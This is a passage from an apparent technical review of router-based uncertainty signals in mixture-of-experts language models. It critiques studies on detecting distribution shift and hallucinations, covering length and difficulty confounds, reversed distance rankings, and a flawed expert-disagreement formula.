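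The two approaches would be easy to compare on the same questions, but neither Li nor Li and Wicker report the distance baseline. The 5,000 OpenBookQA training questions are enough to estimate the mean and covariance of Granite's 1,536 coordinates, and the vector at the final token is already available. The ordinary router reduces those coordinates to 40 logits, so a distance computed from all 1,536 can use information that is not available to gate entropy.

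#### Distances that rank inputs backwards

Distance from familiar data can fail to detect a shift even when the hidden states contain the information needed to detect it. Saghir used nine numbers to summarise how hidden states change across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, then tested how well they separated hateful posts from ordinary posts, which served as the familiar group. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance from the familiar group had an AUROC of 0.444 on the same numbers and posts.

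The hateful posts had a mean farther from the centre of the familiar group, but they were also more tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance from the centre equals the squared distance of its mean from the centre plus its variance around that mean. Suppose the familiar inputs lie at −3 and 3 on a line, and the unfamiliar ones at 1 and 2. The familiar group is centred on zero and has an average squared distance of 9, all of it from variance. The unfamiliar group has an average of 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from its mean and 0.25 from its variance. Both unfamiliar inputs are closer to the centre than either familiar one, so using greater distance as the sign of an unfamiliar input gives an AUROC of zero.

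Saghir tested this explanation by stretching or shrinking the unfamiliar group around its own mean until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on the hateful posts but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where the unfamiliar messages had been more scattered. Spread therefore affects the AUROC, but correcting for it doesn't always help and requires knowing which inputs are unfamiliar.

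Router signals could reverse in the same way. Li and Wicker found that gate entropy, both kinds of logit variance and the rescaled entropy were all higher on unfamiliar questions, but they tested only four sets.

### Differences between the datasets

The four unfamiliar sets differ from OpenBookQA in more than subject, and a detector could respond to any of the differences.

#### Length and format

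Saghir found that differences in text length can raise or lower a detector's score. One detector, which measures how the hidden states spread out and drift, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. Saghir then sorted the messages into bins by length and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin. The AUROC fell to 0.530, so nearly all the apparent detection had depended on length. Another detector's AUROC on the same messages rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching, because the difference in length had been hiding a real signal.

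The router results need the same check, at least for law questions, which are often long. A simple version is to score each question by its number of tokens and report the AUROC. If token count alone separated the law questions from OpenBookQA as well as the full-covariance variance does (0.834 on Granite), the router's score would be weak evidence of sensitivity to subject. Matching questions by length would be a stronger check but may leave few law questions to compare. In Saghir's trajectory test on spam, only 30% of the valid messages remained after matching.

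Differences in format are harder to remove because each exam words its questions differently, even though they all go through the same chat template. Many OpenBookQA items are unfinished sentences, while the thesis's sample question from MedMCQA begins "Which of the following". Rewriting the medical questions in the style of OpenBookQA would separate the effect of subject from the effect of phrasing.

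#### Difficulty

ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge offer a partial control for difficulty. Their questions come from the same collection and have the same format, but those in ARC-Challenge are harder. A signal that responded only to subject and format should score about the same on both.

The stronger signals score higher on hard science questions than on easy ones. The full-covariance variance is 0.100 higher on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy in Granite, 0.098 higher in Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.101 higher in DeepSeek-MoE. In Granite, the gap is 0.067 for dropout variance, 0.076 for the ordinary model's output entropy and only 0.021 for its gate entropy. The full-covariance variance's gap between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge in Granite is over two fifths of its gap between ARC-Easy and MedMCQA.

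This suggests that the scores partly reflect difficulty, or something that may go with it, such as longer questions or rarer words. The high score on medical questions is therefore weaker evidence that the router detects an unfamiliar subject.

A better test would compare logit variance between the OpenBookQA test questions that the ordinary Granite model answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly, which requires no new data. The model gets 373 right (74.6%) and 127 wrong. If logit variance were higher on the wrong answers, it would be tracking difficulty within a familiar subject. With these numbers the standard error would be about 0.03, small enough to detect a moderate effect.

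### Detecting errors and detecting shift

People usually want to detect distribution shift because a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But a good detector of shift can be a poor detector of errors. Suppose a model answers 500 familiar questions with 75% accuracy and 500 unfamiliar ones with 50% accuracy. It makes 125 errors on the first group and 250 on the second. A perfect shift detector flags only the 500 unfamiliar questions, which include two thirds of the errors but also 40% of the correct answers, so its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.633. A perfect error detector would have an AUROC of only 0.625 for detecting shift.

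A model can be wrong even on familiar inputs. It may repeat a falsehood that was common in its training data, or its router may select poor experts for a familiar but hard token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* traces these poor selections to training, where the prediction loss evaluates only the selected experts and load balancing depends only on each expert's total use. Neither measures whether another set of experts would have done better on that token.

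Output entropy can also fail to detect errors. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested models with fewer than three billion parameters and found that, in 91% of its test configurations, token entropy was near zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagreed in meaning gave a usable signal, but this requires generating extra answers.

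#### Hallucinations token by token

Fonseca and colleagues ran the most direct test of routing signals as error detectors. They had two MoE models, OLMoE (64 experts per layer) and Gemma 4 (128 plus one shared expert), answer questions with and without supporting evidence. Another language model compared each answer with the evidence and marked the false or unsupported parts. The tokens in those parts counted as hallucinated.

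The table gives the average AUROC over five question sets, for single tokens and for whole answers. The effective number of experts measures how evenly the model has used its experts over the answer so far.

| Signal | OLMoE, tokens | OLMoE, answers | Gemma 4, tokens | Gemma 4, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy | 0.574 | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of expert outputs | 0.442 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.717 |
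| Effective number of experts | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.602 | 0.784 |
| Output entropy | 0.639 | 0.381 | 0.541 | 0.604 |
| Combined classifier (XGBoost) | 0.736 | 0.882 | 0.753 | 0.912 |

Gate entropy is close to useless for single tokens. In Gemma 4, whole answers with hallucinations tended to have lower gate entropy than correct ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. Reversing the sign would raise the score from 0.327 to 0.673, but one would need labelled examples to know to do this, and the reversed signal would do worse than guessing on OLMoE.

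Expert disagreement does little better at detecting hallucinations token by token. Fonseca and colleagues expect the selected experts' outputs to be less similar on hallucinated tokens. If their scores treat high similarity as the sign of hallucination, using low similarity instead gives an AUROC of about 0.56 in both models.

Their formula is also an impure measure of disagreement:

Σ_i Σ_j g_i g_j cos(e_i, e_j)

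Here e_i is the output of expert i and g_i is its routing probability. The sum includes each expert's similarity with itself, which is always 1. Two experts with unrelated outputs get a similarity of 0.50 if their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.82 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. The measure rises when the router concentrates its probability, even if the experts disagree just as much. Leaving out the terms with i = j and dividing by the sum of the remaining weights would fix this.

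#### How much of the hallucination result comes from routing

The measures of expert usage look much stronger for whole answers. The entropy of expert usage reaches 0.884 on Gemma 4, but answer length may explain part of that. Gemma 4 selects eight of its 128 routed experts per token. The usage entropy over those experts is therefore at most log 8, or 2.08, for a one-token answer, but can approach log 128, or 4.85, for a long one. In the training data, 13% of Gemma 4's answers with evidence contained hallucinations, against 85% without it, and several of the printed examples with evidence are just a name or a number. A signal that measured only length could therefore separate the two groups fairly well. Comparing answers of equal length would show how well usage entropy separates them without the effect of length.

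The OLMoE scores are also imprecise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 381 of OLMoE's 400 answers contained hallucinations. With only 19 correct answers for comparison, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.57 is about 0.06. The labels add some noise, since the judging model and a human annotator disagreed on 27 of 200 answers.

The combined classifier uses all the routing signals along with scores from attention and hidden states, and it outperforms each individual signal in the table. Unlike fixed scores such as gate entropy, it was trained on labelled hallucinations, so the best comparison is HaluNet, a trained detector that uses the model's output probabilities and hidden states but no routing signals. HaluNet's average AUROC for whole answers is 0.851 on OLMoE and 0.901 on Gemma 4, against 0.882 and 0.912 for the combined classifier. The routing signals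 may account for some of that difference, but the two detectors also differ in architecture and in their other inputs.

Fonseca and colleagues justify the routing signals as measures of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that the theory does not strictly apply to language models, so they rely on earlier evidence from Pavlitska and colleagues' work on driving images. Some of their own test questions cover news from after the models were trained, where a lack of knowledge is a likely cause of error. But gate entropy was a weak or reversed signal on average across the five test sets, so its modest success at detecting shift does not carry over to detecting hallucinations.
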